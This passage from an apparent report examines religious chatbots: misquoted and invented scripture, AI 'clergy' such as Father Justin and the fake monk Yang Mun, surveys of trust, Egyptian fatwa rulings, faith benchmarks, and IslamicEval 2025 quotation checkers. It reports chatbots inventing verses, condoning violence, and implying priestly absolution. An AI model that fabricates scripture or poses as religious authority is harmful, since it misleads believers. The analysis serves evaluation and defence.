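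A chatbot's name reveals little about how reliably it handles scripture. According to *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), QuranGPT lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as its model. On the IslamicMMLU benchmark, GPT-3.5 did barely better than guessing at matching Quranic verses to their numbers. QuranGPT may do better if its software gives the model the relevant verses, but users can't tell that from the name. Several other Islamic chatbots, including IslamicGPT.com and Shaykh.AI, provide little information about their models or data.

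Bible Chat, an app with more than 25 million users, advertises an AI "trained exclusively on Scripture", as Futurism reports. This is hard to take literally, because the King James Version has fewer than 800,000 words, far too few to teach a language model to converse in modern English. A user who believes the claim could reasonably conclude that the chatbot has no other text to mix in with the Bible.

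Some chatbots are based on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture in which the god Krishna advises the warrior Arjuna. Ali's *When Bhagavad Gita Goes GPT, What Happens to Priests?* counts at least five that had appeared in India since February 2023 and reports that they frequently condoned violence. One approved of killing to protect one's *dharma*, or duty, and cited passages from the Gita. Those passages may well have been genuine, because Krishna does urge Arjuna to fight in a battle. Checking the citations would not have exposed the chatbot's error, which was to turn advice to a warrior on a battlefield into a general permission to kill.

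Vikas Sahu, a business student from Rajasthan, made GitaGPT, one of the most popular of these chatbots, which gained 100,000 users in a few days, according to Madan. GitaGPT tells users that they are texting with a god. Tabla reports that Sahu added safeguards after early versions made controversial statements in Krishna's voice.

A chatbot that speaks as a god can go beyond scripture and deliver a message of its own. If it invents a verse of the Gita, a reader can search the book's 700 verses and find that the verse isn't there. If it writes that Krishna has a new instruction for this user today, remedies that compare answers with a text can't settle the claim, and believers have to decide whether God speaks through software at all. In *When machines speak as gods*, a Muslim response to GitaGPT, Ahmad observes that believers have historically seen direct dialogue with God as an honour for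 prophets and saints. Most Muslims also hold that prophethood ended with Muhammad, so they would reject a new revelation whatever it said. But someone who already believes that the chatbot speaks for God has no such test. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, describes how AI delusions often begin with ordinary questions about life.

### AI-made clergy

Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched an animated AI priest called Father Justin on 23 April 2024. According to America (2024), the organisation's IT director said the character had an "authoritative yet approachable" manner, and he was confident that users would not mistake it for a human. But the character called users "my child" and indicated that it could absolve sins and preside at weddings, according to The Catholic Weekly.

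The organisation withdrew the title "Father" the next day. In *Just “Justin” for Now*, its president, Check (2024), explains that it chose a priest "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority", and out of respect for the clergy. He adds that it had not expected anyone to seek absolution from a computer graphic. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer used a religious persona to make answers seem authoritative. It also suggests that preventing users from mistaking software for a human is not enough, because a person can know that Justin is a program and still take its answer as the Church's.

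In August 2026 Religion News Service reported on several other AI-made religious figures. The best known is Yang Mun, an elderly monk in a saffron robe with more than 2.5 million Instagram followers. His creator, Shalev Hani, is an Israeli marketer who says he has earned more than $300,000 from the character, according to Columbia News Service's *Millions Found Comfort in a Buddhist Monk. But He Was Never Real* (2026). Some of the videos carry an AI label, but the website explicitly describes Yang Mun as a real person. According to one video, he was born in a Chinese village in 1939 and moved to Kansas as a child.

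Three experts who reviewed the videos for Columbia News Service said that Yang Mun offers generic wellness advice that doesn't come from any Buddhist scripture. His robe and face make the advice believable, as a reference does for an invented hadith, but a follower who wanted to check it would have no sutra to look up.

Rabbi Goldman, an AI-generated Orthodox rabbi, had more than 1.5 million Instagram followers before the platform removed the account. In his videos, he promised to reveal what Jews know about money and promoted a $9 guide to investing like them. Rabbi Mois Navon, an engineer in Israel, told Religion News Service that the character was "a deep fake for antisemitism". Viewers might accept the old stereotype about Jews and money from someone who looked like a rabbi, even if they wouldn't from a stranger.

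Some AI clergy disclose what they are. Shaykh AI, which draws on the teachings of the Sufi teacher Nurjan Mirahmadi, answers that it is neither human nor a spiritual authority. A University of Texas project built a system using more than 1,000 hours of recorded talks by the Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda. When he tested it, it could point him to the video and the moment in which he had said something, which he found "very difficult to dispute". Users of such a system can check a quotation by watching the video, which is impossible with Yang Mun.

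### Whether people trust chatbots and check their answers

In November 2025 the Barna Group asked 1,514 American adults whether spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Christianity Daily reports that 30% agreed at least somewhat, including 34% of practising Christians and 40% of millennials.

People can trust a chatbot and still worry about its accuracy. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports that 83% of practising Christians worry that AI will misinterpret scripture, and 48% would trust it with their spiritual growth. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% hold both views. Worrying about errors in general may not lead someone to check a particular verse, and the poll didn't cover whether people check.

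*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans about moral advice. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two studies. Religious practice therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. Most of the link seemed to come from a general habit of asking many sources for advice. Seeing AI as a moral authority also explained part of the link, but no more than half as much as the habit did in either study.

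This is weak evidence that religious people revere chatbots. A one-time survey can't establish causes, only eight of the respondents were Muslim, and nobody asked them about quotations. In the second study, the link between religious practice and asking AI was also stronger among people with better access to other sources of moral advice, which complicates the idea that people turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to ask.

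Experiments with robots suggest that a religious persona can even reduce trust. Worshippers at a Buddhist temple and a Taoist temple found robot preachers less credible than human ones, according to Neuroscience News' *Robo-Religion*. But these worshippers could see that the preacher was a machine, whereas many of Yang Mun's followers apparently could not. The experiments also compared robots with humans, so they can't show whether people would trust "Shaykh AI" more than plain ChatGPT.

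Muslim students often have a specific reason to doubt a chatbot's religious answers. Darmu'in, Nasikhin and colleagues (2025) interviewed six Malaysians studying in Indonesia for *Perceived Barriers to ChatGPT Integration in Islamic Studies Education*. The students distrusted ChatGPT on religion because it has no *sanad*, the chain of teachers through which Islamic knowledge passes (for a hadith, also called the isnad). One student, who described the sanad as a chain connecting believers to the Prophet, admitted that ChatGPT's information "sometimes appears convincing". The doubt therefore comes from knowing how Islamic knowledge is supposed to reach people, and someone without that training may not share it.

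Students use chatbots despite having doubts about them. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Studies* (Che Nordin, Othman and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the Islamic studies students surveyed in Malaysia used AI tools, mainly ChatGPT (58.64%). In *Chatgpt dan Konstruksi Otoritas Keagamaan Generasi Z*, Ardana, Kristiyaningrum and Harfiani (2026) interviewed students of Islamic education in Medan, Indonesia. All of them named speed as their main reason for using ChatGPT, but most said that its answers still need checking against the Quran, hadith, commentaries, journals or a lecturer.

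These interviews probably overstate how much people check. Students of religion know they are supposed to verify sources, and may tell a researcher that they do even if they don't. They are also much better at checking than most users. Outside religion, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people rely on chatbots when they search for information, found 19 participants who said in written comments that they trust chatbots by default, 31 who said they distrust them, and 149 who didn't mention trust. One participant who uses ChatGPT all day admitted to "kind of blindly" trusting it.

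Research on religious chatbots hasn't filled the gap. Meservy, Broadbent and colleagues (2025), in *Techno-spirituality*, let volunteers try a spiritual chatbot and asked how it affected their faith. Many were enthusiastic, but their enthusiasm doesn't show whether they would have noticed a false verse. Davis, Cotter and colleagues (2025), in *God(bots) and Authority*, are studying how developers present such products, whether as assistants, avatars of a religious figure or "angels" with access to higher knowledge. They write that the authority of these tools has received "limited scholarly attention".

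Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by giving Muslims a mixture of real and invented hadith, presenting the same answers under a plain name or a shaykh's name, and recording who opens the source. They could also vary whether each answer has a reference number, to measure how much an exact citation adds to belief.

### Which harms have happened

The clearest recorded case of distress involves a false monk, Yang Mun, rather than a false text. Maria Wickersham, a Seattle therapist who uses mindfulness to manage anxiety, had felt that his videos put her own thoughts into words. She told Columbia News Service that the deception felt like a betrayal and would make her question whether she could trust anything.

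There is less evidence of wrong practice. Religion News Service reports that Father Justin heard at least one user's confession and replied with what sounded like absolution, which only a priest can give in Catholic teaching. A Catholic who believed it might not go to a real confession, but the user may simply have been testing the software. Yang Mun told followers with back and hip pain to drink coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for three days, and nobody has reported how many did. In tests, chatbots have also given many false rulings that could lead people astray, such as an inheritance share twice as large as the Quran allows. But there seems to be no recorded case of a family dividing an estate wrongly, or a believer breaking a fast, because of a ruling that a chatbot invented.

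In other subjects, invented references have already appeared outside chatbot conversations, as with the apparently nonexistent excavation report in a student's essay. But nobody seems to have traced a chatbot's invented verse from a conversation into sermons or social media, so the wide circulation of corrupted scripture is still a prediction. Gruenewald's fear for Bible translations is also a prediction.

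An article in Asia Times describes numerous cases in which chatbots condoned or encouraged self-harm or harm to others after long conversations. It is unclear how much a religious persona adds to this danger.

Other harms are only feared so far. Verhoef asks whether Jesus chatbots could manipulate people politically or even replace Jesus for some believers. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* reports that a majority of practising Christians worry that AI will cause people to lose their faith.

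The lack of recorded cases is only slightly reassuring. Most of these conversations are private, and a person who believes an invented verse doesn't know there is anything to report.

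## How religious bodies and scholars have responded

Official religious statements on chatbots seldom reject AI altogether. Egypt's national fatwa authority permits the technology in general but forbids Muslims to rely on it for a religious ruling. Other bodies and scholars accept it as a research aid if a qualified person checks the results. One prominent Buddhist translator wants to keep it off the website that publishes his canon. Several Christian and interfaith groups test models and press developers to improve them. Few of these responses deal mainly with invented passages.

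### Rulings against relying on chatbots

The most detailed ruling comes from Dar al-Ifta, the Egyptian state body that issues fatwas. Someone who often used AI applications to learn about Islamic law asked whether this was allowed. In September 2025 the Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, replied that Muslims may not rely on such applications for fatwas. Dar al-Ifta's *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* gives his reasons in English.

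Ayyad treats AI like any other tool, which Muslims may use for a lawful purpose. But a mufti, a scholar qualified to issue fatwas, conveys God's law to the person who asks. Jurists therefore require a mufti to be a legally accountable Muslim who is honest, upright and able to derive rulings. Ayyad argues that AI applications lack a sound method for deriving rulings and can't identify authoritative sources or assess the information they receive. Some rulings also depend on local custom. He cites the thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi, who considered it ignorant to keep applying such a ruling after the custom had changed.

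Ayyad gives no example of a false answer and no error rate. He says experience has shown that the answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings. Many models' results on tests of Islamic law support him, but the best models already answer most standard inheritance questions correctly, so his objection about accuracy may weaken. In the Arabic original, he writes that no program *so far* matches the flexibility of a qualified human. His conditions for a mufti are a more lasting obstacle, because a model that never made a mistake would still not be an accountable Muslim of good character.

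The scope of the ban is less clear. Ayyad describes a fatwa as an answer that clarifies what Islamic law requires. Someone who asks how many cycles the dawn prayer has wants a fact found in any primer, and may not think of the answer as a fatwa.

The ruling is also a good example of an answer readers can check. For the hadith he quotes, Ayyad names the companion who transmitted it, the collection and the compiler's grade. He gives page numbers for the jurists he cites. In the tests by Akbar and colleagues, chatbots often left out this information.

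Dar al-Ifta took a similar position on interpreting the Quran, which Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reported in January. It forbade Muslims to rely independently or entirely on AI for this and referred them to recognised commentaries and trusted scholars. Ayyad wanted to protect the Quran from conjecture, according to Gulf News' *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* The words "independently or entirely" do not rule out using a chatbot to find a commentary and then reading the commentary itself.

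Other Egyptian officials have repeated the message. In July 2026 Mustafa Abdel Karim, an adviser to the Grand Mufti, called ChatGPT a useful research aid but not a final reference for fatwas. Vetogate's *Azhari Scholar Warns of the Danger of Using AI in Issuing Fatwas* (2026) reports him saying that specialists have not necessarily reviewed the data behind it. He compared asking a non-specialist about religion to asking someone who isn't a doctor about an illness. On 1 December the head of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs also said that AI tools are not an approved religious reference, according to Shorouk News' *Secretary-General of the Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs* (2026).

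An older objection from Singapore doesn't depend on how often chatbots make mistakes. In *Chat-GPT, Muslim Cyberspace and the Construction of a Critical Islamic Epistemology*, Abdul Fareez (2023) argues that ChatGPT cuts texts off from their authors and recombines them, so a reader can no longer trace an idea to its source. He quotes the early scholar Ibn Sirin, who told Muslims to consider whom they take their religion from. He also believes that students learn character as well as facts from a teacher, and that no chatbot can supply that character. MUIS, the Islamic Religious Council of Singapore, published the essay through its research programme, but it is his own opinion and not a ruling.

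This argument applies even when a chatbot quotes a genuine hadith without naming the source. Linking each quotation to a reliable edition would address the complaint about lost sources, but not the one about lost teachers.

*The Harms of Using AI for Islamic Matters*, a warning from the Jamiat, a South African body of Muslim scholars, carries the byline "By ChatGPT". A note explains that the chatbot wrote it when asked for an essay on the harms of using AI for religion. The essay correctly explains that AI predicts text without verifying religious sources, and warns that it may misquote hadith or mix forged reports with authentic ones.

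Presenting this as a confession may be good rhetoric, but it isn't evidence, because ChatGPT could have written an equally fluent essay on the benefits if asked. A Muslim who believes the essay because ChatGPT wrote it is going against its advice. The essay also cites no verse, hadith or named scholar, so it avoids the errors it describes but gives readers nothing to look up.

### Allowing AI under a scholar's supervision

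A ban is hard to follow for people with no scholar nearby. *Fatwā and AI*, a review of research on chatbots and muftis, lists access in remote areas, consistency and the ability to handle many questions among AI's advantages, and a lack of empathy among its drawbacks. Tawheed Khan, a hospital administrator in Leeds, told the British magazine Hyphen that he usually asks ChatGPT because he doesn't want to be a nuisance to an imam (Imran, *AI has ‘revolutionised’ Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?*).

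In *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*, Egypt's Dar al-Ifta describes combining classical scholarship with modern technology as an essential service for Muslims living in non-Muslim societies. In *Resolving Family Issues*, Ayyad imagines a teenager asking whether the Prophet would use AI if he were alive today. He answers that the Prophet taught Muslims to use the tools available to them for human well-being and in keeping with moral values.

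In August 2025, Egypt's Dar al-Ifta held a two-day conference on training muftis for the age of AI. Al-Dhaheri (2025), the head of a university in the United Arab Emirates, praised Egypt's efforts to connect religious values with renewal in *Speech at the Conference on Forming the Rightly Guided Mufti in the Age of AI*. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from the Malaysian university UMK, takes a position similar to Egypt's. It accepts AI as support for scholarly research, provided that it never takes over the mufti's authority. Neither the speech nor the university's guidance is a ruling by a national fatwa authority.

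A mistake by the Muslim Council of Britain, an umbrella body for British Muslim groups, shows how supervision can fail. The council published a Friday sermon that wrongly gave the text of Quran 33:10 as "and the believing men and women thought good of Allah". The real verse describes an attack from above and below, when eyes wavered, hearts reached throats and people had all sorts of thoughts about God.

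The false wording resembles 24:12, a question about why believing men and women did not think well of one another when they heard a slander. It could be a mixture of two verses, like the one Llama 3 apparently produced about inheritance. The council deleted the sermon after people pointed out the error. It declined to tell Hyphen exactly what had happened, but in its apology it called for "rigorous scrutiny" when using emerging technologies to communicate about faith. If a chatbot supplied the verse, this is a documented case of an AI-invented verse reaching a published sermon.

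The council planned a conference on responsible AI instead of giving up the technology. But "scrutiny" is too vague to follow as a procedure. A scholar who reads a draft for its general sense will probably miss a wrong word in a familiar-sounding verse. Hallak noticed one missing letter only after comparing every word with a printed Quran.

Rafaqat Rashid, academic director of Al Balagh Academy, an Islamic education centre in Bradford, told Hyphen that staff use AI for presentations, summaries and assessments, and that the academy runs courses on ChatGPT for imams and parents. He doesn't trust AI with classical research, because it sometimes gives references that aren't in the original text. He reports error rates of up to 50% in the academy's own tests of AI on interpreting the Quran and classical texts. The figure is hard to compare with other results without the questions or the marking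 rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Quranic Exegesis* also found ChatGPT's interpretations lacking in accuracy and depth compared with those of traditional scholars.

Some academics expect the accuracy problem to disappear. Eric Atwell, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds who has supervised research on AI and the Quran since 2010, thinks AI will eventually become totally trustworthy. Shoaib Malik, who lectures on science and religion in Edinburgh, regards hallucination as a temporary hurdle. He expects the harder question to be whether people trust AI more than traditional authority. Better accuracy would remove Rashid's objection but leave Abdul Fareez's objections largely intact.

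### Catholic and Jewish statements

The Vatican has written about AI at length, but mostly about broader questions than how chatbots quote religious texts. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, mentions hallucination as a way false content can spread unintentionally. It also warns against looking to AI in place of God, and argues that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible because, unlike them, it at least appears to speak.

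Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, which the Vatican presented in May 2026. In it, he warned that AI could erode human judgment, deepen inequality and make war easier, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*. The warning about judgment matters most for religious chatbots, since someone who lets a chatbot decide what scripture contains has stopped judging for themselves. Catholic Answers applied a narrower principle when it withdrew the title "Father" from its AI priest.

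Jewish statements on invented citations are scarce. In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved a responsum on AI by Rabbi Daniel Nevins, which considers matters such as responsibility for what machines do and whether a robot could perform a commandment. In Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), Rabbi Daniel Feldman of Yeshiva University urges people who care about religious values to engage with those driving the changes in AI. His comment is not a ruling on whether Jews may ask a chatbot about Jewish law.

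### Keeping AI out of the canon

Bhikkhu Sujato, a monk who co-founded SuttaCentral and translated much of its Pali canon into English, proposed on its forum that the site stay completely free of AI. Unlike the Egyptian rulings on what a believer may rely on, his proposal concerns what a scripture website publishes.

Such a rule is useful in practice because people need a collection that no model has altered to expose an invented sutta. If a website mixed machine-made translations with human ones, other sites could copy the errors and developers could train new models on them. Someone who later searched for an invented phrase might then find it on a site they trusted. Bodhipaksa had a similar problem on a smaller scale when Google displayed the fake quotations he was trying to debunk.

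The rule also has a drawback, because machine translation could give readers at least a rough idea of the untranslated parts of the Chinese Buddhist canon. If the trusted websites don't offer it, readers may paste the Chinese into a chatbot and get a translation with no label or review. A website could reduce both risks by storing machine translations separately and labelling every page, but readers could still copy a passage without the label.

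*The use of artificial intelligence in the creation of electronic Mushafs*, from Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, covers digital copies of the Quran and AI-generated recitations. It starts from the legal principle that things are permissible unless evidence shows otherwise. The Quran's fixed text makes a digital copy easier to check. YouVersion uses AI for Bible search but does not offer an open-ended chatbot.

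### What American pastors want from AI

Nearly all American Protestant pastors worry that AI will misinterpret scripture, but few want it to avoid the subject. The Barna Group surveyed 1,514 adults in November 2025 and, working with the technology company Gloo, questioned 442 Protestant pastors online in December. The surveys found that 94% of pastors, 83% of practising Christians and 74% of all adults had this concern, as Mbah reports in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*.

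Misinterpreting is not the same as misquoting. A pastor may worry that a chatbot will explain an accurately quoted verse badly, so the 94% doesn't show how many worry about invented ones. Barna's more detailed questions were also about interpretation. It asked what AI should do when a passage has more than one established reading:

| What AI should do | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
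| Explain the main interpretations without choosing one | 60% | 26% |
| Identify the best or correct interpretation | 10% | 26% |
| Give only the most widely accepted interpretation | About 5% | About 20% |
| Avoid interpreting the passage | 9% | 19% |

Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds* reports the last row differently. It says nearly 20% of practising Christians wanted AI to leave disputed passages alone and about twice as many pastors agreed. If each person chose one answer, the pastors' figure can't be right, because their answers would add up to about 115%. The 9% fits the other figures.

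Practising Christians were more willing than pastors to let AI settle a dispute, but also more likely to want it to stay out of one. The pastors' preference resembles how many of them prepare sermons, by comparing commentaries before deciding what to teach, whereas an ordinary reader may only want to know what the passage means.

Barna also asked how AI should show uncertainty about a disputed passage. The most popular choice, picked by 42% of pastors and 32% of practising Christians, was to display several interpretations side by side. Another 32% of pastors wanted AI to cite scholarly disagreements and identify the sources behind each view, while 21% of practising Christians preferred caveats or disclaimers. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, argues that people can follow a citation back to the scholarship but learn from a caveat only that a disagreement exists.

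That is true if the citation is real. But models did badly on IslamicLegalBench when asked which other jurists an author cites. Christian commentaries may be easier for models because so many are online in English, but a chatbot that confidently names four commentators could still have invented any of them. Pastors who want citations therefore also need a way to check them.

### What three faith-led benchmarks measure

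Some religious organisations test models themselves and publish the results to influence developers. For its *AI Christian Benchmark*, The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, asked seven AI platforms seven questions that people often search for on Google, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" Seven Christian scholars graded the answers by hand. Answers scoring 65 or more broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century summary of Christian belief, while those scoring 80 or more reflected the network's own founding documents and historic Protestant confessions.

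A version of DeepSeek R1 came first, the search service Perplexity came a close second, and Meta's model came last. The average score across all the platforms was 66 for "What is the gospel?" and no higher than 57 for any other question. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o lost points largely because they presented Christian, Muslim, Jewish and secular views side by side. When asked about the resurrection, DeepSeek affirmed it from the perspective of Christian faith and the New Testament, while Meta's model emphasised the limited evidence.

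These scores measure which perspective a model takes by default, not whether it knows Christian doctrine. The Gospel Coalition itself says that every platform could score 100 if the user asked for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. The scores also don't measure how accurately a model quotes the Bible. The network lists the winning model as "0528 Qwen3 8B", a small version of DeepSeek R1. In Kaiser's test, a different model of about that size misquoted most of the Bible passages. A pastor who chose a chatbot by its theological score could therefore end up with one that often misquotes the Bible.

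The Gospel Coalition also draws a doubtful conclusion from repeated wording. Several platforms began most of their answers to a question with nearly the same sentence, which the Coalition considers mathematically improbable without human interference. But a language model assigns high probability to the same opening every time it receives the same question, so repetition is normal and isn't evidence that somebody inserted the sentence. Developers do train models to be cautious about religion, and this may explain much of the difference in scores.

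Its recommendation to developers is more persuasive. It calls for chatbots to answer questions about a religion from the viewpoint of that religion's adherents, then offer other perspectives, and to do the same for every faith. This would suit someone who asks what Christians believe about hell, but a chatbot can't tell from "Does God exist?" which religion's answer the user wants, if any.

Gloo's Flourishing AI Benchmark has a wider scope. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) describes its 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including relationships, health, money, character and faith. The highest score among 28 models was 72 out of 100, and faith was one of the weakest areas. The benchmark is meant to assess whether a model's answers help people live well, so its overall score doesn't measure how often the model alters a verse. Gloo sells AI tools to churches, so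 it has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots serve Christians poorly.

The third benchmark, AllFaith, covers many religions. Researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities released its first datasets in May 2026. They asked 1,125 American adults whether they expected answers to ethical and personal questions to mention religion, then checked how often 14 models did so. For questions about grief and loss, people expected religion 59% of the time and the models included it 16% of the time. The figures were 55% and 10% for family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for ethical questions such as lying to a friend.

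David Wingate, the Brigham Young computer scientist who led the research, told Axios that the models sent people to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to clergy. The gap between people and models is harder to interpret, because people may expect religion to come up without wanting it in their own answers, and Americans may expect it more often than people in less religious countries. Axios reports that the researchers want models to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that a user wants it.

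AllFaith also tests whether models encourage people to convert to some faiths and discourage them from others. Nearly every model favoured Catholicism and was biased against Jehovah's Witnesses, according to Baylor University, and Grok had the strongest biases. Axios lists the Baha'i faith among the religions that every model favoured, but Baylor says Grok was biased against it. A model that is neutral about conversion could still invent scripture for every religion, which this test would not measure.

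Better representation could even increase the number of false quotations. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about grief, every answer that mentions religion quotes one verse, and 5% of those verses are wrong. If 16% of answers mention religion, the chatbot gives eight wrong verses. If 59% do, as people in the survey expected, it gives about 30. These assumptions are invented, but they show why developers who respond to AllFaith should also measure quotation errors.

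### Why developers consult religious leaders

AI companies have started to ask religious leaders for advice, mainly about morality. At the presentation of the Pope's encyclical, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that no lab can answer the moral questions AI raises, but that religious traditions have considered them for millennia. Anthropic says it has met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Meta, Google and Amazon have sent representatives to the Vatican, according to *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026).

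The case for these meetings is that engineers who build a product for billions of people shouldn't decide alone what it treats as right. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, attended one at Anthropic with Christians from several denominations. The company explained its models in simple terms, and the guests responded. They discussed topics ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Sullivan was impressed by how seriously Anthropic took the subject, but her account doesn't show whether the discussion changed any of its models.

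Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the idea of religion that may lie behind such consultations. He argues that if developers assume every religion contains a set of moral principles they can extract, they will favour some traditions and distort others. Thinking of religion as a "rule book" suits religions centred on scripture, especially Judaism, Christianity and Islam, better than those whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. It also leaves out ritual, relationships and the untidy ways people practise their faith.

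Keane's criticism applies most directly to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. Averaging may work for questions such as how much to give to charity, but many religious rules have no middle position. A chatbot that blended the Sunni schools' views on the charity due at the end of Ramadan, for example, would state a rule that no school teaches.

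Extracting principles also makes exact wording seem unimportant. A developer who values a verse for its message about mercy may not mind if the chatbot changes a few words but keeps the message, whereas for the believer who recites it, the words themselves are scripture. Theologians can explain to developers why the wording matters, but preventing the error requires checking the chatbot's answer against an authoritative text.

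## Checking quotations against the source

Software can compare a chatbot's quotations with an authoritative text before the user sees them. This should be easiest for the Quran, which has a fixed text and fits in a small file. In the main competition on this task, the best systems correctly judged about nine in ten quotations. But the teams that tried to repair wrong quotations did hardly any better than a program that repaired none.

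### From a wrong quotation to a right one

In Hallak's test, ChatGPT-4o quoted a phrase from Quran 5:42, labelled it 5:41, and wrote *yasma'una* ("they listen") instead of *samma'una* ("listeners"). A program needs five steps to correct a mistake like this.

Checking a quotation starts with finding it in the answer. Quotation marks and phrases such as "God says" help, but chatbots don't always use them, and everyday Arabic is full of Quranic words. Someone who says *al-hamdu lillah* ("praise be to God") about the weather is using words from 1:2 without quoting it. *Context-Aware Extraction of Quranic References* describes a tool in which a language model picks out the expressions that the writer probably meant as quotations, and fixed rules then check their wording. Developers who control the chatbot can more easily have it mark its own quotations. Packagist's *quran-validator*, a free program,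 comes with instructions for the model to put a tag and a reference around every verse it quotes. The program also looks for untagged Arabic after phrases like "Allah says".

The next step is to normalise both texts so that harmless differences in spelling don't look like errors. Ordinary Arabic software often mishandles the small raised alif in printed Qurans. In *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator*, Elnawasany (2026) lined up all 6,236 verses in the traditional and modern spellings and produced 2,290 word pairs for converting one into the other. Careless normalising can damage the text. *Visual Sanad* (2026), which tests whether AI models notice wrong Quran references in images, uses English translations with the brackets removed, but early drafts of the test also lost the translators' words inside the brackets.

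The program then searches the canon for the nearest passage. It can look for an exact match first and, if there isn't one, count shared words or measure edit distance. In the example, "listeners to falsehood" occurs in both 5:41 and 5:42, so the search should return both verses, and only the words that follow show which one ChatGPT was quoting. Such overlaps are common. *Muslim* (Elnawasany, 2026), a paper about an Arabic voice assistant, reports that 16.5% of verses share their first four words with at least one other verse after the text is normalised.

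The fourth step is to decide whether the quotation matches. Even an exact match can be misleading, because one wrong word may turn a phrase from one verse into a correct quotation of another. If a chatbot quotes the question about inventing lies from 6:144 but begins it with *wa-man* instead of *fa-man*, it has reproduced the words of 6:21. A program will detect the error only if it also checks the verse the chatbot cited.

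Elnawasany's assistant checks users' recitation of the Quran with fixed rules and no language model. It got 122 of 124 test cases right. In both failures, one wrong word made the recitation exactly match a different verse. An earlier test scored slightly higher, at 99.2%, but a missing software component had switched off one of the four search methods. The only sign of this was a warning in the log.

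Finally, the program replaces the wrong text with the right text, or removes the quotation if no real passage is close enough. But if the chatbot invented a verse to support a ruling, the nearest real verse may be about something else, and the corrected answer will then cite genuine scripture that doesn't support the ruling. The *quran-validator* program can expose some inventions by flagging words that never occur in the Quran. But a false verse can consist entirely of Quranic words, as when a chatbot swaps the subject and verb of 17:81.

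### IslamicEval 2025

*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that provides the best evidence on how well these steps work. The organisers put 251 questions about Islam to six models and told them to cite the Quran and hadith. Specialists marked each quotation as correct or incorrect and, where they could, supplied the right text for the incorrect ones.

All six models were small. ALLaM, an Arabic model, got 84% of its verses and 59% of its hadith right. Llama 3.1 8B got 5% of its verses and three of its 564 hadith right. An incomplete verse or a wrong vowel sign counted as an error, but missing vowel signs did not. Nobody checked the references, so a perfect quotation with the wrong verse number counted as correct.

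Thirteen teams took part, but only five of them tried to check quotations. The rest worked on finding passages that answer a question. Quotation checking had three subtasks, each with its own test set of 104 answers:

- **Identification:** mark each character of an answer as part of a verse, part of a hadith, or neither. The score is macro F1, which means the F1 score for each of these three classes, averaged.
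- **Validation:** say whether each quotation is correct. The score is the percentage of right verdicts.
- **Correction:** give the full correct text for a wrong quotation, or say that there isn't one. The score is the percentage of responses that exactly match the specialists' answer.

| Team | Identification | Validation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BurhanAI | 90.1% | 88.6% | 66.6% |
| HUMAIN | 87.2% | 86.1% | 68.2% |
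| TCE | 86.1% | 89.8% | Did not enter |
| Isnad AI | 67.0% | Did not enter | Did not enter |
| mucAI | 44.9% | Did not enter | Did not enter |
| Simple baseline | 36.2% | 70.0% | 67.5% |

The baselines are programs that give the same response every time. The identification baseline marks nothing as scripture, the validation baseline approves every quotation, and the correction baseline always responds that no correct text exists.

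The teams clearly beat the first two baselines. The published validation percentages are consistent with a test of 570 quotations, of which TCE judged 512 correctly and the baseline 399. The correction percentages are consistent with a test of 308 wrong quotations. HUMAIN handled 210 of those correctly, only two more than the baseline, and BurhanAI handled fewer than the baseline. The baseline did so well because the specialists could find no real passage behind about two-thirds of the wrong quotations. HUMAIN's 68% includes every invented quotation that the system correctly left unrepaired, so it is not a repair rate.

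*BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task* (Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of correcting quotations. The team's own search, which tried exact matches before looser ones, scored 66.6%. GPT-5, which used more computing power and was given the scriptures as files, along with tools to search them, scored 61.0%.

Mubarak and colleagues conclude that preventing hallucinations while the model is writing would be better than repairing them afterwards. The correction scores support this, but the validation scores suggest that a program could still help by detecting and removing wrong quotations. The results come from small models, whose errors tend to be crude, so a checker that catches Llama's inventions may miss the single wrong letter that a better model produces.

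### HUMAIN and TCE

HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, judged quotations with a program that compared the texts by fixed rules, while TCE, a team with members from Tanta University in Egypt, had a language model compare them.

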